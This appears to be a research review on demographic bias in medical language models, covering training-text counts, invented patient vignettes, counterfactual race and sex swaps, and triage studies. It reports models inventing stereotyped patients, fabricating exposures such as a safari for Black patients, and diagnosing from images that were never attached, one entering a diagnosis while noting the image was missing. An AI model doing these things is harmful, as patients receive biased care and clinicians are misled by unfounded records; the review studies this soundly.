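Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, applied a similar method to RedPajama, a 1.2-trillion-token collection that imitates the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. They counted how often mentions of 18 diseases appeared near race or gender terms, mainly in windows of 100 words. A race term appeared near only 8% of disease mentions, and a gender term near 43%. Most writing about disease therefore contains no direct information about race, so a model must learn any link between the two from a small part of the text or from indirect clues.

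Black terms made up 46% of the race terms near diseases, although Black people make up about 12% of the US population. White terms made up 38% and Hispanic terms 8%, while these groups make up about 58% and 19% of the population. In the Pile, White terms were the most common. The two projects used different text collections, windows and lists of diseases, and Hansen and colleagues' shorter list included sarcoidosis and lupus, which both affect Black Americans more often. Which group ranks first appears to depend on these choices. The overrepresentation of Black people and underrepresentation of Hispanic people seems more reliable, since it also appears in the Pile's figures for arthritis.

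Hansen and colleagues then compared their counts with the actual demographics of US patients and with the patients GPT-4 invented when asked for typical cases. Sometimes GPT-4 seemed to exaggerate a tendency in the text. Black patients with hypertension and Asian patients with hepatitis B were slightly overrepresented in the text and greatly overrepresented among GPT-4's invented patients. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, however, were underrepresented in the text but overrepresented among the invented patients.

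The theory that more mentions produce a stronger link cannot explain the tuberculosis result. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model might learn a strong association from a small number of passages, or might connect race with illness through something else, such as poverty. Another possibility is that GPT-4's training data contains more about Hispanic patients with tuberculosis than RedPajama, which is only a stand-in because OpenAI has not disclosed the real data.

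### What raw counts miss

A group that people write about often will appear often near almost any disease. In the Pile, White was the most mentioned group and Black the second for all 15 diseases with real prevalence figures, which suggests that the rankings mostly reflect how common the words are. Finding a link between a group and a particular disease requires comparing the group's mentions near that disease with its usual frequency. Chen and colleagues counted 45 Black mentions for every 100 White ones near coronary artery disease, 57 near diabetes and 80 near mental illness. These differences do not follow real disease rates. Diabetes is about 1.5 times as common among Black Americans as among White Americans, while mental illness is about 10% less common among Black Americans.

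Many of the matches have nothing to do with race. An article on leukaemia could mention white blood cells dozens of times, and one on bleeding ulcers could list black stools as a sign. Chen and colleagues tried software that recognises when "white" or "black" refers to people, but it was too slow for the whole Pile. Gender terms cause similar problems. Hansen and colleagues give the example "He discovered ovarian cancer", which adds to the count linking the disease with men.

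Raw counts are also skewed by reporting bias, the tendency to write more about notable events, which also makes sleeping sickness so prominent in text. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats a well-known example in which news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. Similarly, writers often treat White as the default and mention a patient's race only when it differs, so many White patients never enter the counts. Hansen and colleagues think this may partly explain why Black terms were so frequent in RedPajama.

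Large models can overcome some reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, note that "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, presumably because readers already know that bananas are yellow. They tested models on the typical colours of 521 objects. Choosing the colour that appeared most often beside an object's name gave the right answer 36% of the time, and the small models of the day did about as well. The largest version of Google's PaLM, given five solved examples, reached 65%.

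This suggests that a model won't necessarily overestimate how common sleeping sickness is just because people write about it so much. But there is more text that could correct a mistake about the color of bananas. Bananas appear in recipes, children's books and advertisements, some of which say or imply that they are yellow. Very little text gives the share of fevers in Kinshasa that are caused by sleeping sickness.

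### Changing the training text

A correlation between counts and answers cannot show that the counts caused the answers. A stronger test is to change the text and train the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues did this in *Rewriting History* (2025) with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They identified facts that a model had learned during a short stretch of training, such as Paris being the capital of France. They then replaced the documents from that stretch that mentioned both "Paris" and "France" and repeated the training.

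Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed. But the retrained models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would. The models stopped learning the chosen facts completely only when Nadkarni and colleagues removed every document that mentioned either term, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the text. Co-occurrence therefore helps a model learn a fact, but documents that mention only one term also contribute. Many of the documents with both terms did not state the fact, so raw co-occurrence counts are noisy.

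In one experiment, researchers swapped "he" and "she" in training documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. Models retrained on the edited documents relied less on gender stereotypes when working out whom a pronoun referred to. No one appears to have done the equivalent for race and disease, but the result makes it plausible that co-occurrence in training text contributes to the links models learn between them.

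In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) varied the whole training collection instead of selected documents. They trained three model designs on each of three collections, one medical and two from the general web, and gave the nine models cases of patients in pain. When the prompt called the patient Black or Asian, models trained on the medical text tended to give pain drugs a higher probability, and models trained on web text tended to give them a lower one. Different designs trained on the same text also gave different results, so word counts alone could not have predicted them. All nine models had fewer than 180 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and Maslenkova and colleagues suspect that larger models might be less sensitive to demographic cues.

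*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that the bias in ClinicalBERT, a small model trained on notes from a Boston hospital, arises mostly inside the model. Soetan put different races and genders into real sentences from the notes and measured how the model's probabilities for words such as "agitated" and "refused" changed. Of 32 statistically significant changes, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. For instance, "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes on Black patients as in notes on White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man.

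Two problems weaken this evidence. If the model's changes had nothing to do with the frequencies, about 16 of the 32 would run in the opposite direction by chance, which is not far below the 21 that did. Soetan also sorted the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, but the model learned only from the words of the notes, which may not mention race. "Refused" could be frequent in the notes of Black patients without often appearing near the word "Black".

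### Counts for countries

The risk of sleeping sickness depends more on place than on race, but no published study appears to have counted how often training text pairs diseases with countries or regions. The closest study is *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo 2's training text but did not count diseases. China appeared 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times.

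Chan and colleagues tested whether models confuse how often text mentions a country with facts about the country. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the training text, although Brazil is about 15 times larger. Early in training, models tended to pick the more frequently mentioned country when asked which of two was larger. To test whether the frequencies caused this, the researchers trained small models on text that mentioned all countries about equally often, and the tendency became much weaker. With ordinary text, it faded as training went on but never quite disappeared, and the models stayed more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequently mentioned country.

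The small models learned to compare countries correctly only if their training text contained enough sentences that gave the right answer. Larger OLMo 2 models learned to do this from ordinary text. A model's estimate of how common sleeping sickness is in Uige, Angola, might likewise depend on how much of its training text gives the actual number of cases there, as well as on how often the disease appears near "Angola" or "Africa". Researchers could test this by counting those pairings in OLMo 2's training text, changing them and retraining the model. They would need to do the same for malaria to know whether the balance between the two diseases had changed.

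## The patients that models invent for a given disease

Researchers can also look for links between diseases and groups in what a model writes. They ask it many times to describe a typical patient with a named disease, then compare the race and sex of the invented patients with figures for real patients. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, and later researchers have mostly adapted their prompts.

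### GPT-4's typical patients

Zack and colleagues chose 18 conditions. Some, such as COVID-19, affect most groups about equally. Others, such as sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that usually affects the lungs), are more common in certain groups. They wrote ten prompts to request a short patient description, or vignette, and ran each 100 times per condition.

GPT-4 exaggerated several real differences. Of the 935 rheumatoid arthritis patients whose sex it specified, 911 (97%) were women. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1980 estimate that the real share is about 66%, while WHO's *Rheumatoid arthritis* (2023) gives about 70%. For sarcoidosis, 966 of 1,000 invented patients were Black, including 810 Black women.

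GPT-4 also mostly described men when asked for patients with COVID-19 or colon cancer, which are about equally common in both sexes. It generally described too few Hispanic and Asian patients, but too many with hepatitis B or tuberculosis.

Changing the prompt did not fix the problem. Instructing GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group barely changed the results. Instructing it to avoid bias led it to produce too many women and Black patients for every disease. Mentioning Canada or Norway generally raised the share of white patients, but sarcoidosis patients remained disproportionately Black and hepatitis B patients disproportionately Asian.

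Smaller models have similar problems. Ahsan and colleagues found that 98% of the sarcoidosis patients invented by OLMo-7B-Instruct were women, compared with about 64% of real patients. The researchers could also switch the invented patients' sex by altering the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, two Llama 2 models got the sex ratio significantly wrong for 18 of 20 diseases. The exceptions were pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect only one sex.

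These errors matter in teaching even if they never affect a diagnosis. A medical student who learned about sarcoidosis from GPT-4's vignettes would almost never read about a White patient with the disease.

### Reasoning models

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Both models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and newer reasoning models have since overtaken them. The researchers used the same 18 conditions, specified a US population and collected 36,000 vignettes. For each condition, they subtracted a group's share of real patients from its share of invented ones. The table gives the median difference across the conditions, in percentage points, with the range in brackets.

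| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Female | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The median excess of Black patients was only 15 points for GPT-4. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 12 of the 18 conditions for GPT-4, 14 for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. The sex ratio was off by more than 20 points in 12 conditions for both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and in 10 for o3-mini. The newer models were therefore no better than GPT-4 on race, and o3-mini was at most slightly better on sex.

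Some stereotypes differed between models. GPT-4 had invented too many Asian patients with hepatitis B, but o3-mini did not produce too many Asian patients for any condition. Fewer than 0.1% of the vignette pairs that Docking and colleagues compared were near-duplicates, so the wording varied much more than the demographics did.

Docking and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's vignettes. The reasoning used phrases such as "more prevalent in" to justify the choice of patient, but cited no figures. The researchers suggest that reasoning may strengthen a stereotype by bringing it up before the model describes the patient. This is plausible, but 20 vignettes are a small sample, and a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its answer.

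The comparison with GPT-4 is also uncertain, because Docking and colleagues used Zack and colleagues' published figures instead of rerunning GPT-4 with their own prompts. They argue that specifying a US population should have brought the newer models closer to US figures, which would make the comparison conservative. But mentioning the United States made little difference to GPT-4. Running the same model with and without reasoning would better test whether reasoning makes the problem worse.

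### Chinese models and Chinese categories

The categories that matter depend on the country. In China, distinguishing the Han majority from ethnic minorities is more useful than classifying patients as "Asian". In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked three Chinese models, Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k and Baichuan2-turbo, to write vignettes of patients with hypertension, diabetes or hepatitis B. They compared 8,289 usable vignettes with national surveys. The table shows the percentage of patients from ethnic minorities.

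| Disease | National surveys | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 10.3% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Hepatitis B | 11.6% | 27.0% | 1.1% | 0% |

Qwen invented minority patients at roughly two or three times their real share, while the other two models left them out entirely or almost entirely. Each model's figures were similar for all three diseases, which suggests a general tendency more than a learned link between a disease and a group. Liu and colleagues found nothing like GPT-4's association of hepatitis B with Asian patients.

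The models' invented patients also differed in social class. About 43% of real diabetes patients had low incomes, compared with 61% of Ernie's invented patients and 13% of Qwen's. The models erred in the same direction only on hepatitis B, where they overstated the share of patients who were highly educated. The real share was 22%, compared with 38% for Ernie, 85% for Baichuan and 92% for Qwen. The kinds of stereotype a model can have therefore depend on local categories, but even models from the same country can err in opposite directions.

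### Does a typical patient reveal a belief?

The main objection to this method is that a model asked for one patient may describe a prototype, the example that best represents a category. Suppose a model has correctly learned that 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women. If it always describes the most common kind of patient, it will still invent only women. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of their results.

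Models can give examples that do not match their own estimates. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, told GPT-4 about a fictional hobby called "glubbing" and listed how many hours 100 people spent on it. Some prompts described the hobby as healthy and others as harmful. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but when asked for the first number that came to mind, its answer shifted towards the amount the prompt had presented as better.

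Training may encourage this. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences between answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to prefer conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct, so this training can make a model's output less varied. This does not always happen, since the paper also found fine-tuned models whose output was more varied than the data they were meant to match.

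Models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly they favour likely words, cannot explain much of the skew. If a single word decided the patient's sex, a model that gave "woman" a probability of 66% would choose it about 72% of the time at the temperature of 0.7 that Zack and colleagues used. To choose it 97% of the time, the model would need to give it a probability of about 92%. Zack and colleagues also tried temperatures from 0 to 1 and found little difference.

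Models can get patient demographics wrong even when told to match real statistics. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) instructed five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to follow US disease distributions and avoid stereotypes. All five still produced significantly wrong racial distributions for all ten diseases. But each request produced only one patient. To get 66% women over many requests, a model would have to randomise its choice in the right proportion, which is a different skill from knowing the proportion.

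Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking a model directly what percentage of patients are women. They could also use verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as asking a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. If a model gave the right percentage but still made 97% of its invented patients women, the prototype explanation would be convincing. If it answered 95%, it would have learned something false.

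In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) found that 90% of the heart failure patients GPT-4 invented were men, although men make up only about half of real patients. The prototype objection cannot explain this preference for men, because neither sex is a clear majority for the model to represent.

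Sarcoidosis is an even clearer example. The table estimates how many of 100,000 US adults would have the disease, using each group's approximate share of the population. The disease rates come from a health database that *Sarcoidosis in America* analysed for 2010–2013; the Hispanic and Asian rates are as reported in *Epidemiology, Pathogenesis, and Diagnosis of Cardiac Sarcoidosis*.

| Group | Number of adults | Cases per 100,000 in the group | Expected patients | Share of patients |
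|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58,000 | 49.8 | 28.9 | 57% |
| Black | 12,000 | 141.4 | 17.0 | 33% |
| Hispanic | 19,000 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 8% |
| Asian | 6,000 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 2% |

By these figures, White patients are the largest group with sarcoidosis, because there are nearly five times as many White adults as Black adults. Yet 97% of the patients GPT-4 generated were Black. The model seems to have defaulted to the group with the highest rate of the disease rather than the group with the most patients. Such a prototype shows a learned link between sarcoidosis and Black people, but it is a poor guide to the percentage the model would give if asked.

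Some of the skew appears even when the prompt names no disease. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two OpenAI models to generate 250 UK patients each without steering their demographics. The patients' age, sex and ethnicity all differed significantly from census figures. As with Chen and colleagues' sentence templates, researchers would need to subtract this baseline to measure the effect of the disease itself.

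### From a disease's patients to a patient's diseases

A doctor needs to know how likely a patient from a given group is to have a disease. Vignettes concern the reverse, how likely someone with the disease is to belong to the group, so even an accurate estimate of this would not directly answer the doctor's question. Sleeping sickness, for example, is rare in Africa even though nearly all its patients live there. In the sarcoidosis table, 33% of patients are Black, but only 0.14% of Black adults have the disease. If 97% of the 51 patients were Black, about 50 of the 12,000 Black adults would have it, or 0.4%. A model could therefore greatly exaggerate the share of patients who are Black and still correctly rate sarcoidosis as unlikely in a Black patient with a cough.

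The exaggeration could still distort comparisons between patients. Bayes' rule gives the ratio between the disease's odds in Black people and in everyone else:

ratio = odds that a patient with the disease is Black ÷ odds that any adult is Black

The figures in the table give a ratio of about 3.4. If 97% of patients were Black, the ratio would be more than 200. A model that consistently applied the 97% figure would exaggerate the ratio 65-fold, an unwarranted shift of about 4.2 in log-odds. That could easily change which disease it ranked first when the symptoms were ambiguous.

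People make mistakes with these two probabilities too. Agrawal (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, compared chatbots' invented cancer patients with national figures and reported that Native Americans make up 21.2% of US cancer cases. That figure cannot be right, because they are about 1% of the population. It looks like the Native American cancer rate divided by the sum of the rates for five racial groups, a calculation that ignores the size of each group. Compared with 21.2%, a chatbot that invented a realistic share of Native American patients would appear to greatly underrepresent them.

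DeepSeek-R1's reasoning may contain a similar error. "More prevalent in" describes the rate of a disease within a group, but the model used it to choose an invented patient's group. A higher rate justifies choosing a group somewhat more often than its population share, but not nearly every time.

The available evidence suggests that a model's bias in inventing patients is a poor guide to its bias in diagnosis. If GPT-4 applied its stereotypes consistently, it should have ranked the correct disease higher for groups in which that disease was more common, but Zack and colleagues found that it did not consistently do so. Xing and Gouliev had five models both invent patients and rank diagnoses. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 invented unrepresentative patients but showed no significant racial differences in how they ranked diagnoses. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the least representative patients, but its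 rankings differed significantly in only 2 of 60 comparisons between racial groups, compared with 8 for Grok 3.

In Liu and colleagues' study, Ernie made about 80% of its invented patients male, the strongest skew towards men of the three Chinese models. But changing a patient's sex significantly altered Ernie's ranking of the correct diagnosis in only 3 of 19 cases, compared with 9 for Qwen and 8 for Baichuan.

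None of these comparisons rules out a connection, because the diagnostic cases mostly involved different diseases from the vignettes. A model might treat Black and White patients with chest pain alike and still suggest sarcoidosis too readily when a Black patient has a persistent cough. Xing and Gouliev also ran each diagnostic case only ten times per race, so they could have missed small differences.

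Asking a model for typical sleeping sickness patients would reveal almost nothing about how it diagnoses, because a model that invented only patients living in Africa would be almost exactly right. It would be more useful to ask many times for a typical patient with a fever in Kinshasa and count how often the model chose sleeping sickness instead of malaria. The model might still tend to describe the most common case, but that would not explain frequent choices of sleeping sickness, because malaria is more common.

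## Experiments that change only the patient's race or sex

Giving a model the same case several times and changing only the patient's race or sex is a more direct test than asking it to describe typical patients. The results conflict, partly because researchers counted different things. In one recent experiment, a fifth of the answers changed, while in others the models were about equally accurate for every group.

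### Exam questions with a demographic prefix

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 questions from MedQA, a public collection of medical licensing questions. They recorded each model's answer to the original question, then asked it again with a short description in front, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The six prefixes covered White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the original answers (20.3%).

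The paper also gives a rate for each model, from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B, a smaller medical model. These rates average 36%, so they cannot have the same basis as the 20.3%. Each of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 150, so they may be the share of questions for which at least one of the six prefixes changed the answer. That would be consistent with the 68 changes in 900 comparisons that the paper classifies for MedGemma, but not with its remark that one prefix changed more than 80% of OpenBioLLM's answers.

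Some of the changes would have happened without any prefix. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, so a model could answer the same question differently each time. If a model picked its preferred answer 90% of the time and one alternative the other 10%, two runs of the same question would disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The researchers ran each question ten times, which would have let them measure this, but they don't report how often answers changed between runs of the unedited questions.

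The prefix could also change the patient's age. The software kept the age if it recognised one at the start of the question, and otherwise used 45. It missed the age in a question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision, so one version began with a 45-year-old White man and then described the young woman. MedGemma's original explanation had noted that the patient was a young adult, which makes multiple sclerosis more likely. With a prefix, it changed its answer in four of the six versions, and at least two of the new explanations favoured a tumour. An automated judge flagged possible stereotypes about White men and Black women, but the added twenty years could explain the switch just as well. Another question was about the statistics of a lymphoma study and had no patient for the prefix to describe.

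No clinician reviewed whether race or sex should have mattered in each case. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, also checked the explanations for stereotypes. It raised 3,128 flags and labeled 1,932 of them "Other". The 20.3% figure shows that these models' answers change easily, but it doesn't measure how often race or sex changed them.

Other studies avoid some of these problems. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares each patient with a White man who has the same case, keeping the random seed and the rest of the prompt identical. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses cases written by clinicians in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis.

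### Why other studies found no difference

In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 45 short cases. They changed the patient's race by adding a sentence such as "Notice that the patient in the vignette is Black." GPT-4 made the right diagnosis in 44 cases when no race was given, and in all 45 whether the patient was Black, White, Asian or Hispanic. The consensus diagnosis of three physicians was right in 41 cases.

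These cases were probably too easy to reveal a shortcut, because they described typical presentations, such as a boy with diarrhoea after eating undercooked chicken. When the findings point strongly to one disease, even a badly exaggerated prior seldom changes the top diagnosis. The sample was also small, so a perfect score on 45 cases is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 92%.

Triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, was harder. GPT-4 chose the right level in 30 of the 45 cases when race was omitted, 30 when the patient was described as White or as Asian, and 28 when described as Black or as Hispanic. When Ito and colleagues ran the unedited cases three times, the triage level varied between runs in nine of them, so a difference of two cases means little. Among the 15 emergencies, GPT-4 chose correctly for all 15 Asian patients but only 11 Black patients. Even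 that gap rests on just four cases, and an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.125. The study found no evidence of bias, but it could easily have missed a substantial bias.

*DiversityMedQA* (Rawat, Moon and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 1,041 questions with the patient's sex changed and 1,068 with an ethnicity added, running each question five times, so small samples cannot explain its results. Only Llama3-8B showed a significant difference. Its accuracy fell from 35.1% on the original questions to 29.2% when the patient was African. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%, a difference that chance could explain.

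Before the test, GPT-4 screened the questions and removed those where sex or ethnicity might change the correct answer, which were nearly half of the first 1,273. The result is less reassuring for GPT-4 and closely related models, because a model is unlikely to change its answers with ethnicity on questions that the same kind of model has already classified as unrelated to it. Rawat and colleagues had no medical professionals to check the selection.

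Like Deb Purkayastha and colleagues, they drew their questions from MedQA, so case difficulty is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The choice of model may explain some of it. MedGemma was the most accurate of the six models in the 2026 experiment and changed its answers least, while OpenBioLLM was the least accurate and changed them most. Llama3-8B was also the weakest model in its test. But a model that often guesses will often change its answers after any edit to the question, so this pattern does not show that weak models are more prejudiced.

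The difference in measurement probably matters more. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues counted changed answers, whereas Rawat and colleagues compared accuracy. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong answers become right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. Comparing accuracy usefully averages out random variation, but it also averages out real shifts in opposite directions. A prevalence shortcut should produce such shifts. For example, a model that links sarcoidosis with Black patients would do better on Black patients who have sarcoidosis and worse on those who have something else.

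To detect this, researchers would have to sort the cases by whether the stereotype favours the correct answer. The same limitation applies to tests on questions about tropical diseases, including the one in which Asiedu and colleagues found no significant difference between races.

### Invented exposures

A model can also change the facts of the case. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, took 200 published case reports, removed any mention of race and made White, Black, Hispanic and Asian versions of each. They asked GPT-3.5 to write a full report on each patient, with a history, test results, treatment plan and outcome. In 16 of the 200 cases, the researchers judged that the model had changed the patient's background in a biased way. For example, it wrote that Black male patients had been on a safari trip in South Africa.

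In 21 cases, the diagnoses differed significantly between races. Given identical findings, GPT-3.5 could diagnose HIV in a Black patient, tuberculosis in an Asian patient and a cyst in a White patient. Some of these differences may be random, because the researchers used a high temperature, read three reports per group and did not compare reports on patients of the same race. Three team members each read a third of the reports, so no second reader checked their judgements.

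An invented exposure is especially dangerous because it turns a patient's identity into a risk factor that looks legitimate. A doctor should take a recent safari seriously, since travellers can catch malaria or tick-bite fever in parts of South Africa, but a patient's race is no evidence that they went on one. If visiting an affected area multiplied the odds of some disease by 100, a model that invented the visit would add an unwarranted 4.6 to the log-odds, even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

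The error is also hard to notice, because someone who checks the explanation for racial reasoning will find only a sensible remark about travel. If the report goes into the patient's record, the next doctor or model may assume that the patient mentioned the safari. A model could make the same mistake with a Congolese patient who has never left Brussels, inventing a childhood in a village with tsetse flies and then diagnosing sleeping sickness. Yang and colleagues counted altered histories and differing diagnoses separately, so it is unclear how often an invented history leads to a different diagnosis, even for GPT-3.5.

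Newer models can diagnose a disease from demographics alone. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested three vision-language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which accept images as well as text. Vohra asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a picture of a mole, but never attached the image that the prompt mentioned. The prompts usually began with the user's age, race and sex, and each ran 100 times.

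Claude declined to diagnose a mole from a missing image in all 100 runs when it had no demographic information. It named melanoma in 94 runs when the user was a 65-year-old White man, but in 5 when the user was a White woman of the same age. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses more readily for every group. When the X-ray was missing, it named sarcoidosis in 77 runs each for 32-year-old Black men and Black women, compared with 53 for White women of that age. For young White men, it most often named a collapsed lung. Gemini rarely diagnosed anything.

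Random wording effects cannot explain this. Vohra measured the difference between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Adding the description of a young Black patient moved GPT-5.4's X-ray answers by 0.590, while rephrasing the same prompt moved them by at most 0.043. Claude's melanoma diagnoses were more sensitive to wording. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined every time.

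Vohra argues that the experiment cannot distinguish bias from accurate knowledge of prevalence, because melanoma is more common in older White men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. Prevalence could explain the direction of the shifts, but less easily their size. About 0.14% of Black adults have sarcoidosis, according to the earlier sarcoidosis table. People who need a chest X-ray are more likely than other adults to have lung disease, but sarcoidosis would still be far from the most probable finding. GPT-5.4 seems to have named a disease that fits a stereotype of the patient instead of one the patient probably had.

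One result suggests that a model can treat a word for skin colour as if it were evidence of exposure to a disease. GPT-5.4 diagnosed neurocysticercosis, a tapeworm infection of the brain, in 25 of 100 runs for a 32-year-old "brown" man. The prompt did not include where he had lived or travelled. Vohra suspects that the model associated the word with Latin America, where the infection is more common.

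In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude noted in the written explanation that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only that field would record the disease without the warning.

### Triage, treatment and prognosis

Differences in disease prevalence may justify changing a diagnosis, but they are less likely to justify changing the judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. Urgency depends mainly on how ill the patient is, and most triage cases already give the vital signs and symptoms.

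*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 emergency cases, each presented in one version without demographic labels and 23 versions with them. The questions covered urgency, further testing, treatment setting and mental-health assessment, but not diagnosis. Race had little effect on urgency. Only two models showed any significant difference in triage, and Llama 3.1 70B's urgency score was 2.7% higher for Black and Native American patients than for patients without a label.

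The largest effects concerned mental health. GPT-4o's score for recommending a mental-health assessment was 73.3% higher for homeless patients. In a larger version of the experiment, with 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million responses, LGBTQIA+ patients received this recommendation six to seven times as often as other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a similar pattern in cases of digestive illness. The odds of a mental-health recommendation were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients without a label, and 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients.

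Some of this shift could be warranted, since mental illness is more common among homeless people. But Omar and colleagues found that models recommended more advanced tests for high-income patients with the same symptoms, which prevalence doesn't explain well. Wealth does not make a CT scan more useful, but wealthier patients may be more likely to get one. The models may have learned which groups usually receive a kind of care, which is different from learning which groups tend to have a disease.

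Yang and colleagues also found differences in treatment. GPT-3.5 recommended significantly better treatment for White patients in 11 of 200 cases, and it estimated higher costs for the White patient than for the Black patient 59% of the time. GPT-4's cost estimates were more balanced. The researchers also asked both models to predict whether 200 other patients had survived, all of whom had died. GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.9% of White patients and 61.3% of Black patients. The researchers treat the lower figure as favourable to White patients, although it means the predictions were less accurate for them, and the gap is small enough to be chance.

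Another triage experiment shows why the comparison group matters. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used records of 352 children and a five-level urgency scale. They added one line of background information to each record and told the models to ignore race, language, insurance and similar details. They first checked whether each of the ten models gave the same answer when nothing in the record changed, and dropped one model that did so for fewer than 4% of the children.

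With the general model Qwen2.5-7B, adding that a child was Black changed the urgency level in 19.0% of cases. Adding that the child was White changed it in 15.9%, and adding that the family spoke English changed it in 19.0%, so most of the effect apparently came from adding a line at all rather than from the child's race. The direction of the changes also barely differed by race. For Black children, 10.5% of cases became less urgent and 8.5% more urgent, a net shift of 2.0 points toward less urgent. For White children, the net shift toward less urgent was 1.7 points.

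Larger and more specialised models were often less stable. When Aljohani and colleagues added a race or language to the cases, a text-only version of MedGemma 27B changed its answer in about 72% of them, usually by more than one level. No plausible difference between groups of children could justify such large and frequent changes.

Changing a patient's race or sex can also affect a model's prognosis. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) edited 1,001 intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital and asked eight models to predict whether each patient would die and how long they would stay. Changing race or sex had small effects on average, though for some models it moved as many as 23% of predictions into a different category. Where the effects were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for White and Asian patients.

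Changes in these predictions are weak evidence about the models' clinical judgement, because the predictions were only about as accurate as guessing. The models chose the right length of stay, out of four equally common categories, between 23% and 31% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

The same experiment also gives reason to doubt results from short test cases. When Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues changed a vital sign in a full note, the predicted length of stay moved to another category in 3.4% of cases on average, compared with 29.0% when the notes were cut down to a few basic facts. If changing demographic details has a similar effect, a short exam question will make a model look more sensitive to race than it would be with a patient's full record.

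### Attempts at correction

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) tested this on difficult cases from a medical journal. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to avoid bias reduced its accuracy by 3.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, which left the gap between them almost unchanged. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for men and fell by 0.5 for women. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed less with the first instruction, and no prompt worked best for every model.

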